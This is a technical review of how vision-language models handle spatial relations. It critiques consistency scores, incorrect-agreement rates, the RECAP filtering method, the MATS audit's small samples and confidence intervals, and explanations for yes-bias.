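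InternVL3.5-8B therefore often had information about the spatial relation when it accepted a false statement. With a *d′* of 1.7 and no bias toward yes or no, it would have accepted about 20% of the contradicted What's Up statements instead of the 78% it did accept.

However, a model's bias toward yes or no can change with the prompt. Liu, Qiu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Qwen3-VL-8B to check the relation from both objects and, where possible, against a third. The model's yes rate rose by 14.3 points on VSR, to 67.6%, and by 9 points on What's Up, to 53.5%. Most of the answers that changed had been correct.

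The choice of test may matter even more. In *ChainMPQ*, Wu, Wang and Cai (2025) ran InternVL3.5-8B on R-Bench, the relation questions of Wu and colleagues, and on MMRel, which tests spatial, action and comparative relations. Their reported scores imply that the model accepted about 88% of true relations on R-Bench but only about 23% of false ones, compared with about 45% of false ones on MMRel. The same model's rates thus range from 23% to 86%. R-Bench covers actions as well as positions, and its false questions may be easier to reject. The prompts differ too, so these results don't show which difference matters most.

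The three models in the table are open and have at most 8 billion parameters, so their rates are a poor guide to the commercial models of late 2026. Bio-VQA included open models of up to 38 billion parameters, but Rayeed and colleagues say they can't tell whether commercial models such as GPT-5 behave the same way. Zhang and Lu's pair score for GPT-5.4 implies only that the model accepted at most about 62% of the contradicted single-fact claims, and the true figure could be far lower.

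### Dropping the least certain answers

Wrong agreement would be less of a problem if models were unsure whenever they wrongly agreed, because people could then ignore the uncertain answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues tested this by measuring confidence as the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of yes and no. They dropped the roughly 20% of answers with the smallest differences and calculated the incorrect agreement rate on the contradicted statements that remained. They compared this with their own method, RECAP, which drops the same share of answers by a different rule.

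| Model | Statements | All answers | After dropping the least certain 20% | After dropping the 20% that RECAP rates riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VSR | 21.8% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | What's Up | 27.4% | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | VSR | 86.3% | 94.6% | 80.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | What's Up | 78.4% | 82.8% | 70.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VSR | 67.2% | 72.5% | 54.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | What's Up | 68.8% | 75.8% | 58.0% |

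Dropping uncertain answers helped Qwen3-VL-8B a little but raised the incorrect agreement rate of the other two models, probably because they lean strongly towards yes. Confidence measures how far the evidence lies from the threshold for saying yes. If that threshold is very low, the evidence for most false statements lies well above it, and the evidence for the few that the model rejects lies just below. The model's correct rejections are then among its least certain answers. InternVL3.5-8B said no to only 94 of the 1,249 VSR statements, so dropping a fifth of its answers could easily remove most of those 94.

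RECAP also tests the model on the opposite relation. If the model has answered yes to "left of", RECAP subtracts the margin for "right of" from the margin for "left of". Suppose the margins for "left of" and "right of" are 2.0 and 1.8 for one photograph, and 0.9 and −1.5 for another. The model answers yes to "left of" both times and is more confident about the first photograph. But the first gets a RECAP score of only 0.2, because the model would accept "right of" almost as readily, while the second gets 2.4. A lean toward yes that adds the same amount to both margins cancels out.

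RECAP requires less evidence for a "no" than for a "yes", because "left of" can be false without "right of" being true. Either a low margin for the claim or a high margin for its opposite is enough. For "on", whose opposite is "below", RECAP also checks "above", but gives it half the weight because "on" and "above" are usually true together but aren't equivalent.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues set the cut-off using a labelled fifth of the data, which they kept separate from the test. They used the same fifth to decide whether low confidence should also count against an answer. RECAP uses confidence only if the model accepts clearly fewer than half of the false statements and ranking answers by confidence identifies wrong yeses better than chance. Over 20 random splits of each dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B met both conditions in 39 of 40 cases, and the other two models never did.

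InternVL3.5-8B still has a high incorrect agreement rate after RECAP because it gives more wrong yeses than the filter can remove. On What's Up, about 59% of all its answers were wrong yeses. Even a perfect filter that dropped 20% of the answers would leave an incorrect agreement rate of about 71%, which is about what RECAP achieved. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the lowest rate such a filter could reach is about 57%, and RECAP reached 58.0%. On VSR, RECAP's rates were further above these minimums.

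RECAP also helped on GSR-Bench, another set of spatial statements, whose photographs appear in neither VSR nor What's Up. Compared with dropping the least certain 20%, it reduced the incorrect agreement rate from 2.5% to 0.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 47.1% to 23.1% for InternVL3.5-8B, and from 94.6% to 76.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

A simpler method achieves much of RECAP's advantage over confidence. Liu, Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier on the same labelled fifth, using only the model's confidence and its yes-or-no answer as inputs. On What's Up, this classifier left an incorrect agreement rate of 70.9% for InternVL3.5-8B and 59.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to RECAP's results. For Qwen3-VL-8B it left 6.3%, much lower than RECAP's 19.3%. The classifier could learn from the labels that most What's Up statements are false, which wouldn't help on a balanced test.

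Asking about the opposite still helps tell wrong answers from right ones when all the answers are yes. Among the What's Up statements to which LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes, RECAP rated a wrong yes riskier than a right one 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for confidence. RECAP takes about five calls to the model per statement and needs access to the model's probabilities.

RECAP did worst on depth. For What's Up statements about "in front of" and "behind", Qwen3-VL-8B had an incorrect agreement rate of 16.5% after the least certain 20% were dropped, compared with 27.3% when relying on the opposite relation. Liu, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to viewpoint, hidden parts of objects and differences in size, which make the answers about both relations unreliable. They also warn that one error in perception can affect both answers because they come from the same model. If the model mistakenly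 places a cup behind a plate when it is in front, it will accept "behind" and reject "in front of", and may be confident in both answers.

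## Consistency scores, and why a flip is not a correct answer

A model that reads a relation backwards gets both statements in a pair wrong, but its verdict still changes when the tester inverts the relation word. Thube's Spatial Consistency Score (SCS) can't distinguish this model from one that gets both statements right, because it counts only the changes:

SCS = (1/*N*) Σ [*v*(*sᵢ*) ≠ *v*(*s̄ᵢ*)]

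Here *N* is the number of pairs, *v*(*sᵢ*) is the verdict on a statement, and *s̄ᵢ* is the same statement with the opposite relation. The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match.

If one member of each pair is true and the image contradicts the other, there are four possible outcomes. In the table, the first letter is the verdict on the true statement and the second is the verdict on the false one.

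| Outcome | Raises | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| TF | SCS and the correct-pair score | Reading the picture correctly, luck, or a preference for the relation word in the true statement |
| FT | SCS and the incorrect agreement rate | Reading the relation backwards, judging from the wrong viewpoint, luck, or a preference for the relation word in the false statement |
| TT | The incorrect agreement rate | Ignoring the relation word, a habit of saying yes, or deferring to the speaker |
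| FF | None of the three | A habit of saying no |

Using the same letters for the share of pairs with each outcome:

SCS = TF + FT

correct-pair score = TF

incorrect agreement rate = TT + FT

accuracy = ½ + ½(TF − FT)

The last formula holds because a TT or FF pair contains one right answer, a TF pair contains two and an FT pair contains none. SCS adds the right flips (TF) and wrong flips (FT) together, while accuracy depends on the difference between them.

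These formulas need a true statement in every pair. When both relations are false, the correct outcome is FF, which lowers SCS.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two invented models each judge 100 pairs.

| Model | TT | TF | FT | FF | SCS | Correct-pair score | Incorrect agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 45% | 40% | 55% | 67.5% |
| B | 5 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 45% | 20% | 30% | 47.5% |

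B has the same SCS as A and a lower incorrect agreement rate, so B would look better in an audit that published only these two scores. But B rejects most statements of both kinds, and when its verdict changes, it is wrong more often than right. A agrees too readily, but eight in nine of its changes are in the right direction. A's *d′* is about 1.2, and B's is slightly below zero.

SCS and the incorrect agreement rate don't determine the share of FT pairs. With A's two scores, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, so accuracy could be from 27.5% to 72.5%. The range is narrower for a strong model. If SCS is 95% and the incorrect agreement rate is 3%, at most 3% of pairs can be FT, so the model got at least 92% of pairs right.

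Publishing the true-acceptance rate as well removes the uncertainty. With *H* for the true-acceptance rate and *F* for the incorrect agreement rate,

correct-pair score = ½(SCS + *H* − *F*)

For A this gives ½(45% + 90% − 55%) = 40%.

### What guessing scores

Suppose a model ignores the picture and says yes to each statement independently with probability *p*. It produces TF and FT with probability *p*(1 − *p*) each, so its expected SCS is 2*p*(1 − *p*) and its expected correct-pair score is half that.

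| Yes rate | Expected SCS | Expected correct-pair score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 18.75% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% |

If training lowered a guessing model's yes rate from 90% to 60%, its SCS would rise from 18% to 48% even though it still ignored the picture, so a tester should compare SCS with the value expected from guessing at the model's own yes rate. Model A says yes to 72.5% of statements and model B to 27.5%, and both rates give an expected SCS of 39.9%. With only 100 pairs, an SCS of 45% isn't clearly higher than that. The correct-pair scores are more informative. Guessing at either yes rate would give 19.9%, and B scores about that while A scores about twice as much.

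The formula assumes that the two answers are independent, but they aren't if the model prefers one word. A model that accepts every "left" statement and rejects every "right" statement has an SCS of 100% on any set of left-right pairs. If "left" is the true relation in half of them, its correct-pair score is 50%, twice the highest value in the table. Its TF and FT shares are equal, though, so its accuracy is still 50%. If "left" is true in most of the pairs, the correct-pair score is above 50%.

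The chance score also depends on how many of the labels a model uses. On the three-label test by Zhang and Lu, a model that chose among the labels at random with equal probability would get both members of a pair right one time in nine. A model that never used "unknown" and guessed between the other two would get both right one time in four. Neither model uses the picture, so the lower score doesn't mean worse perception.

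### Unreadable answers that look like flips

A program that computes SCS by checking whether two outputs differ also counts "TRUE" and an empty output as different. Suppose a model answers TRUE whenever it gives a readable verdict, but 10% of its outputs, at random, are unreadable. Exactly one answer will be unreadable in 18% of the pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the program will report an SCS of 18% for a model that never changed its verdict.

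Treating every output other than TRUE as FALSE is worse because it also affects the correct-pair score. The same model would then have TF on 9% of the pairs and FT on another 9%. If the unreadable outputs all came after false statements, all of these apparent flips would count as correct pairs.

A flip should therefore require one readable TRUE and one readable FALSE. The tester should also report how many pairs have two readable verdicts. If 90% of single statements get a readable verdict and the failures are independent, only 81% of pairs will have two.

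Small parsing choices can greatly change a model's score. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 23 VLMs on questions about real rooms. In 602 replies, Kimi-VL gave an answer but left out a required field. The model scored 33.1% on the questions without images under a rule that accepted such replies, and would have scored 6.5% without that rule.

### Requiring both answers to be right

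Song and colleagues count a pair only if both answers are right, which SCS does not require. Their questions are neutral ("Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?") and so don't measure wrong agreement, but the same four outcomes apply. The table shows results for four of their ten VLMs on photographs from What's Up. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the role-reversal score.

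| Model | Accuracy | Both right, roles reversed | Both right, locations swapped | One right, roles reversed | Both wrong, roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.85% | 81.03% | 78.31% | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 84.49% | 72.88% | 70.33% | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.31% | 89.17% | 88.49% | 10.3% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.32% | 94.30% | 92.23% | 4.0% | 1.7% |

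The calculation works because each question belongs to exactly one role-reversal pair. If *A* is the accuracy and *R* is the share of pairs with both answers right, then 2(*A* − *R*) is the share with one right answer and 1 − 2*A* + *R* is the share with none.

Each question has two options, so a model that gets only one question in a pair right has usually given the same answer to both. Most of the failed pairs are of this kind. A preference for one option can explain them, and so can a failure to track which object the question is about. A habit of saying yes can't, because these aren't yes-or-no questions.

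Random errors would produce a similar drop from accuracy to pair score, so the drop by itself is not evidence of inconsistency. If LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's errors fell on questions at random, it would get both answers right on about 79% of pairs (0.8885²). Its pair scores are 81.03% and 78.31%. The other three models' pair scores are within two points of the square of their accuracy, so for these four models the pair scores add little information beyond accuracy.

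Pair scores are more informative for the text-only language models that some of these VLMs are built on. Vicuna was 50% accurate on written descriptions of drawn scenes but got no pairs right. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten about 25% of pairs right. On descriptions of What's Up scenes, its 7B and 13B versions were 52.86% and 50.61% accurate, but their role-reversal scores were 7.63% and 2.94%. Both versions almost always repeated their answer when the roles were reversed.

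Mistral, the language model inside LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, behaved differently on the drawn scenes. It was 44.92% accurate and got both answers right on 24.80% of role-reversal pairs, so it must have got both wrong on about 35%. Its answer therefore changed on about 60% of pairs, but in the wrong direction more often than the right one. Mistral would score far higher than Vicuna on a metric like SCS, even though it was less accurate.

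Interventions can also increase flips without improving accuracy. Song and colleagues found a direction in models' internal states that marks whether an object is the one the question is about or the reference point. They estimated it on drawn scenes and amplified it while models answered questions about What's Up. When LLaVA-1.6 was given text descriptions, its role-reversal score rose from 52.2% to 54.9%, but its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.1%. These figures imply that flips rose from about 72% to 80% of pairs, and that most of the extra flips produced two wrong answers.

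The intervention worked better elsewhere, raising the role-reversal score in all nine combinations of model and input, and accuracy in eight of them. With photographs as input, LLaVA-1.6 gained 3.3 points on role reversal and 1.8 points in accuracy.

### Counting two wrong answers as consistent

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) uses a consistency score with the same limitation as SCS. The benchmark pairs a question such as "Which object is on the left?" with a mirrored version ("Which object is on the right?") or a reworded one ("Is the mug on the left or right of the cube?"). A pair counts as consistent if the model gets both questions right or both wrong.

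When a mirrored pair has two objects to choose from, a model that gets both answers wrong has named both objects in the wrong order, which is equivalent to FT. A model that guesses at random gets a consistency score of 50%, and one that always names the same object gets 0%. Eleven of the 46 entries in the ranking scored below 50%, and the lowest scored 11.1%. Scores that low suggest that those models mostly repeated an answer instead of guessing.

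Across the models, which were mostly from 2025, consistency rose with accuracy (correlation 0.891). GPT-5 led on both, with 97.1% consistency and 78.5% accuracy. InternVL3.5-14B had nearly the same consistency, 94.6%, but only 68.3% accuracy. This gap doesn't show that it was consistently wrong about relations, because the consistency score uses only questions about relations in a single picture, while accuracy also covers harder tasks such as imagining an object after it has turned.

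Claude Sonnet 4 is a better example. Its scores on the relation questions imply an accuracy of about 70%, and its consistency was 71.7%. If the pairs cover those questions evenly, about 15% of all pairs were consistent only because both answers were wrong.

A model can be consistently wrong because it judges from the wrong viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues showed models two pictures of a person turning their head and asked which way the person had turned. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 97% of the time when the question asked for the viewer's left or right, but only about 17% of the time when it asked for the person's own, apparently because the model kept using the viewer's perspective. On inverted statements about the person's own left and right, a model like this would have a high SCS and a very low correct-pair score.

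### When the answer should stay the same

A model's answer should change only if the correct answer changes. Inverting the relation or swapping the objects' roles changes the correct answer, but doing both leaves it the same.

When the camera moves, some answers should flip and others should stay the same. From the opposite side of a table, left and right swap, and so do front and back, but the distance between the cup and the plate doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues tested the reversal by telling models which of two objects was in front and asking which would appear closer from the back. The models only had to reverse the order given in the prompt. Four small models, including InternVL3-1B and Gemma-3-4B, chose the wrong object more than 90% of the time, which means they kept the original order.

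When the two answers in a pair should match, the chance level is one minus the chance level for SCS. A model that answers yes at random with probability *p* gives matching answers with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). At a yes rate of 90%, its answers match on 82% of pairs, and a model that always answers yes passes every pair.

Combining both kinds of pair removes this advantage. If a tester averages the share of inverted pairs on which the verdict changes and the share of equivalent pairs on which it stays the same, a guessing model scores 50% whatever its yes rate, and so does a model that always answers TRUE. But a model that reads every relation backwards still scores 100%, so this average can't replace checking the answers against the picture.

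A model can give stable distance estimates without measuring anything. Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, asked models for the distance in metres between two marked regions. Their test has 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of regions and shows each pair from two to ten viewpoints. The true distance doesn't depend on the viewpoint, so a model that can measure it should give a stable answer.

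The table compares three VLMs with ZoeDepth, a program that estimates depth from an image. The last column gives the probability that two answers picked at random from all of a model's answers are the same. It is calculated from the paper's measure of how concentrated the answers are.

| Model | Average error | Share of answers that are its most common number | Two random answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
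| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 55.5% | 31.2% |

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral gave the same number for more than half of the questions, although the distances varied widely. Its estimates would therefore often match across viewpoints even if the image had no effect on them. But these figures pool answers for all pairs, so they don't show how often a model's estimates for the same pair agreed. The evidence for such agreement is a set of individual examples in which the estimates stay fixed and wrong as the viewpoint changes.

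The averages also hide large differences between settings. Qwen2-VL-7B was off by 1.03 m on average in one set of real indoor scenes and by 16.57 m in outdoor driving scenes.

Bhat and Yamasaki also compared the models' internal states for views that produced the same estimate. The states differed in Qwen2-VL-7B but were nearly identical in SpatialRGPT, a VLM specialised in spatial questions. A new viewpoint changes many other things in the picture besides the distance, so the difference in Qwen2-VL-7B doesn't show that the model encoded the distance and failed to use it.

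### Linked answers in current models

In *Seeking in Space*, a model starts from one view of a room, can take up to 40 steps to look around, and then answers several questions at once. Some of the questions are linked, so one answer limits what the others can be. The main results include 84 links in which a model estimates two distances and also picks the greater one. In another 53, a model answers a question about what someone would see when standing at object A and facing object B, then the same question with A and B swapped, which reverses left and right in the correct answer.

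The six proprietary models broke at most 2.9% of the distance links. This is weak evidence that the distances were right, since a model that underestimated every distance by a third would break no links. Of the 23 models in the study, 20 tended to underestimate distances.

The mirrored questions were harder. In the table, "own route" means the model chose where to look, and "best route" means it received the pictures from the shortest route showing all the evidence. The first column covers all questions that had an answer, not only the linked ones.

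| Model | Questions attempted, own route | Mirrored links broken, own route | Mirrored links broken, best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.3% | 23.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.2% | 36.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.4% | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.8% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 72.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% |

Random answers would break 75% of the mirrored links, because each question has four options. Some smaller models did worse. InternVL3.5-8B broke 90.6% on its own route, and VST-7B-RL, a model trained for spatial tasks, broke 92.5%. A model that gives the same answer to both questions breaks every link, so these rates suggest repeated answers, as do the lowest scores in SpinBench.

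Liu and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a symptom of error, not a separate failure, partly because no model broke a link when all its answers were right. For the mirrored questions, this is true by definition, since two correct answers are always mirror images. The fall in broken links when models received the right pictures, from 23.5% to 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, is better evidence. Of the direction errors that model still made on the best route, 83% were wrong on only one axis, such as front-right instead of front-left. It had mostly found the object but not worked out where it was from the required viewpoint.

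The reverse doesn't follow, because two wrong answers can also be mirror images of each other. The study doesn't report how often that happened.

GPT-6.1 Terra is the exception to the pattern. It broke the fewest mirrored links on its own route, but more when it had all the evidence. This is probably because the study counts a link only if the model answered both questions, and Terra declined many questions on its own route. Its rate of 10.3% there fits either 3 broken links out of 29 or 4 out of 39, so at least 14 of the 53 links didn't count. Terra got 44.5% of all viewpoint questions right on its own route, compared with 72.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, which broke more links but attempted every question.

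## The MATS audit and how much its numbers can support

In September 2025, Thube published MATS, a single-author preprint that reports a Spatial Consistency Score (SCS) and an incorrect agreement rate (IAR) for four models. Two of the models almost never changed their verdict when Thube inverted the relation word, and they agreed with about three quarters of the statements that the image contradicted. The study is small, and some of its conclusions go further than its numbers support.

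### What the audit measured

Thube used two sets of statements. The first consists of pairs based on VSR, the human-written statements about everyday photographs. The second consists of absurd statements about spatial relations, colours and the presence of objects. The prompt required the generative models to answer TRUE or FALSE.

| Model | Type | SCS | IAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Generative VLM | 1.2% | 78% |
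| Qwen-VL-chat | Generative VLM | 3.1% | 75% |
| CLIP | Contrastive encoder | 57.1% | 12% |
| SigLIP | Contrastive encoder | 68.2% | 8% |

Thube concludes that instruction-tuned generative models have a "pathological truth bias" and that contrastive encoders are far more robust. Thube also acknowledges that the statements cover few kinds of relation, and that a forced choice between TRUE and FALSE may give different results from an open question. The scores are also specific to the released model versions and prompt templates tested, so other models may behave differently. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer generative model, accepted only 22% of the contradicted VSR statements in the RECAP study.

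### How few pairs there were

Thube reports a 95% confidence interval for each score. These intervals imply roughly 55 to 85 pairs per model. The counts below are reconstructed to fit the published scores and are not from the paper.

| Model | SCS | Counts that fit | 95% interval for those counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.2% | 1 of 84 | 0.2% to 6.4% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | 3.1% | 2 of 64 | 0.9% to 10.7% |
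| CLIP | 57.1% | 32 of 56 | 44.1% to 69.2% |
| SigLIP | 68.2% | 45 of 66 | 56.2% to 78.2% |

The paper's own interval for CLIP is 44.1% to 69.4%, almost the same as the one in the table. If the reconstruction is right, LLaVA's score comes from a single pair, and a change of verdict on one more pair would have doubled it.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. The more familiar formula takes the observed share *p* of *N* items and adds and subtracts 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For one flip in 84 it gives −1.1% to 3.5%, which includes impossible values. For no flips at all it gives exactly 0%, as if 84 pairs could prove that a model never changes its verdict. Wilson's method instead finds every true rate that is compatible with the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

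[*p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares the methods on simulated tests with a known true rate. With 100 items, the familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well even in smaller samples, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating every rate as equally likely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the familiar formula, but Miller mostly has in mind tests with thousands of questions, where the choice makes little difference.

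### What an SCS near zero means

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat changed their verdict on hardly any pairs, so the relation word had almost no effect on their answers. The paper calls some of its scores indistinguishable from chance. CLIP's are, but the two generative models scored far below the 50% expected by chance, even allowing for the small sample.

Guessing TRUE more often than FALSE lowers the expected score, but only to about 34% for a model that guesses TRUE for 78% of statements. To score 1.2%, a model would have to guess TRUE about 99.4% of the time.

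What this implies about LLaVA-1.5 depends on which statements produced its IAR of 78%. If they were the same VSR pairs, each with one true statement, the true-acceptance rate must lie between 76.8% and 79.2%, because the two rates can't differ by more than the SCS. LLaVA would then have accepted both statements for most photographs and rejected both for about a fifth, apparently responding to the objects or the photograph rather than the relation. But if the 78% comes mainly from the absurd set, LLaVA may have answered TRUE to nearly every VSR statement, which would look more like a general bias toward answering yes. Separate true-acceptance rates for the two sets would settle this.

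The near-zero score also may not hold in general. In the RECAP study, which used a larger sample, LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted about 96% of true statements and 69% of false ones on What's Up. Its verdict therefore differed on at least 27% of the pairings of a true and a false statement about the same photograph. This result could differ from the near-zero score because of the different pictures or how verdicts were read in RECAP, and the false statements weren't all direct opposites of the true one. Still, it would be unsafe to say that LLaVA-1.5 ignores relation words in general.

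### How the encoders got their scores

Thube compared the encoders' scores for rival sentences. Thube must have calculated SCS in some way other than comparing the two members of a pair, because that would have given CLIP 100%, apart from ties, instead of 57.1%.

The encoders' SCS may have been calculated in at least two ways, both of which are inferences. Each statement may have been compared with a different alternative, so that both statements in a pair could score above their alternatives or both could score below. Or SCS may measure accuracy, as the share of pairs in which the true statement scored higher. An encoder that guessed without bias would get about 50% under either method. CLIP's interval includes 50%, so its score is not evidence that it can tell a relation from its opposite. SigLIP's interval lies above 50%, but if its score counts changes of verdict between paired statements,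 some of those changes may have been in the wrong direction.

Other findings also give reason for caution about the claim that encoders are robust. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that ten encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2, performed at chance when telling left from right. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say their earlier research showed that dual encoders such as CLIP can't reason about space because of how their vectors are arranged.

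If an absurd statement names the wrong colour or an object that isn't in the image, an encoder can reject it by recognising colours and objects. It may therefore get an incorrect agreement rate of 12% without detecting any spatial relation. The comparison with a rival sentence may also have lowered the encoders' rates.

One of the remedies Thube proposes is to let a CLIP-style encoder check a generative model's claims and veto the false ones. Such a checker might catch an absent object or a wrong colour, but the evidence about left and right suggests it would do little better than chance at judging which side of the plate the cup is on.

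### What it takes to rank two models

LLaVA-1.5 agreed with 78% of contradicted statements and Qwen-VL-chat with 75%. If each rate is based on about 84 statements, the audit would reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The gap of more than 60 points between the generative models and the encoders is far too large to be noise, but the two groups performed different tasks.

Wilson intervals also assume that the items are independent. If several pairs concern the same photograph, a model that misreads the photograph may get all of them wrong. If 84 pairs came from 21 photographs, with four pairs each, and a model's result were always the same for all four, the test would have only 21 independent observations. Miller measured the effect of such clusters on tests of language models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, accounting for the clusters made the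 standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) about three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

The usual remedy, as for *d′*, is to resample whole photographs with all their pairs and recalculate the score, repeating both steps several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for questions with several paraphrases, and cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

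Resampling gives too narrow an interval for a score like LLaVA's. With one flip among 84 photographs, the interval is 0% to 3.6%, while Wilson's upper limit is 6.4%. Bowyer and colleagues also found resampled intervals too narrow in small samples. In their simulations of small clustered tests, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals. A tester who can't fit such a model should use more photographs and fewer statements about each.

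When two models judge the same statements, the tester should compare them statement by statement. Some statements are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's result from the other's removes much of this shared variation. Let δ be the difference in incorrect agreement rates that the audit should be able to detect, and *q* the share of statements on which the two verdicts differ. Applied to TRUE/FALSE verdicts, Miller's formula for the number of contradicted statements becomes

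*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (*q* − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table applies the formula to two models with rates of 75% and 80%.

| Share of statements with different verdicts | Contradicted statements needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 310 |
| 20% | About 620 |
| 35% (the two models' verdicts are unrelated) | About 1,090 |

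Detecting the three-point gap between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat would take about 1,700 statements if their verdicts differed on 20% of them, and about 3,100 if their verdicts were unrelated. These numbers rise when statements share photographs. If sharing makes the standard error 1.5 times as large, the audit needs 2.25 times as many statements, or about 1,400 instead of 620. By this standard, even the VSR test in the RECAP study, with about 590 contradicted statements, is barely large enough to rank two models five points apart.

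MATS is one of many studies with small samples. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, concluded that experiments too small to detect the effects they look for are common in natural language processing research. The software *evalci* (2026) calculates how many items are needed to detect a given gap and can simulate models that find the same items difficult. It also adjusts for multiple comparisons, which matters for MATS because its four models allow six pairwise comparisons, and each added comparison raises the chance that at least one looks significant by accident.

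### Whether instruction tuning causes the agreement

Thube suggests that training for helpfulness and fluent conversation rewards a model for agreeing. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The comparison in MATS can't test this idea, because the generative models and the encoders also differ in architecture, training data and training objective, and Thube gave them different tasks.

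RLHF is unlikely to be the direct cause in LLaVA-1.5. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages of training, one that connects the visual encoder to the language model and one that teaches the combined model to follow instructions from examples. LLaVA-RLHF is a separate model, which according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) did 60% better than its baselines on a test that penalises hallucination. RLHF may still have influenced LLaVA-1.5 indirectly, because the model's training data include ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, whose answers RLHF helped to shape.

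"Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning", the LLaVA-1.5 paper, gives a simpler explanation for the original LLaVA's tendency to say yes: its training data lacked yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5 added question-answering data, a better connector between the image encoder and the language model, and higher-resolution images. On the hardest part of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, the 7B model's F1 score rose from 70.1 to 84.2. F1 combines the share of present objects the model says yes to with the share of its yes answers that are right, and a model that always says yes scores 66.7. Half of POPE's questions call for a no, so a score of 84.2 means that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said yes to at most about 38% of those.

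This is much lower than the 67% to 78% of contradicted statements that LLaVA-1.5 accepted in RECAP and MATS. The model can reject false claims about objects, so an incentive to agree with everything doesn't explain its results on relations. The improvement on POPE also suggests that the content of the instruction data matters more than whether a model was instruction-tuned at all, although the other changes to the model may have contributed.

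Researchers have proposed causes of wrong agreement other than a reward for pleasing the user. Chan, Suresh and colleagues, in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, attribute it to excess attention on the system part of the input, which leaves less for the image and the question. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, found that ten VLMs relied too much on text when it conflicted with the image. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* reports a similar preference in six VLMs on simple tasks, including ones where the text reversed a spatial relation. On harder tasks, the models relied more on the image. Tests of this kind present the text as information, while MATS presents it as a claim to check, so the same preference may not explain both results.

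Qwen-VL allows a better test of instruction tuning, because its developers released a base model as well as the chat version that Thube used. The two share an architecture, so a higher incorrect agreement rate in the chat version would be much stronger evidence that tuning raises the rate. The base model may not follow an instruction to answer TRUE or FALSE, so the test should compare the probabilities of the two words in both versions. It should also include true statements, to separate a change in sensitivity to whether a statement is true from a change in the general tendency to answer TRUE.

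### What the patching experiment located

Thube also used activation patching to look for the parts of the models that produce the errors. The experimenter records the internal values of one part of a network while it processes one input, called the donor, and copies them into the same part while the network processes another. If a wrong answer becomes right, that part can influence the error. Patching corrected the answer in about 23% of the LLaVA trials, and Thube reports that it worked best in "mid-to-late cross-attention" layers. In one case, a patch changed the verdict on an absurd statement from TRUE to FALSE. The effects held up against control runs with random donors and with the model's own values, but Thube notes that success depended on the donor. In CLIP, a patch raised a statement's score from 0.18 to 0.25, but the result was not a verdict, and the statement was about colour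 rather than spatial relations.

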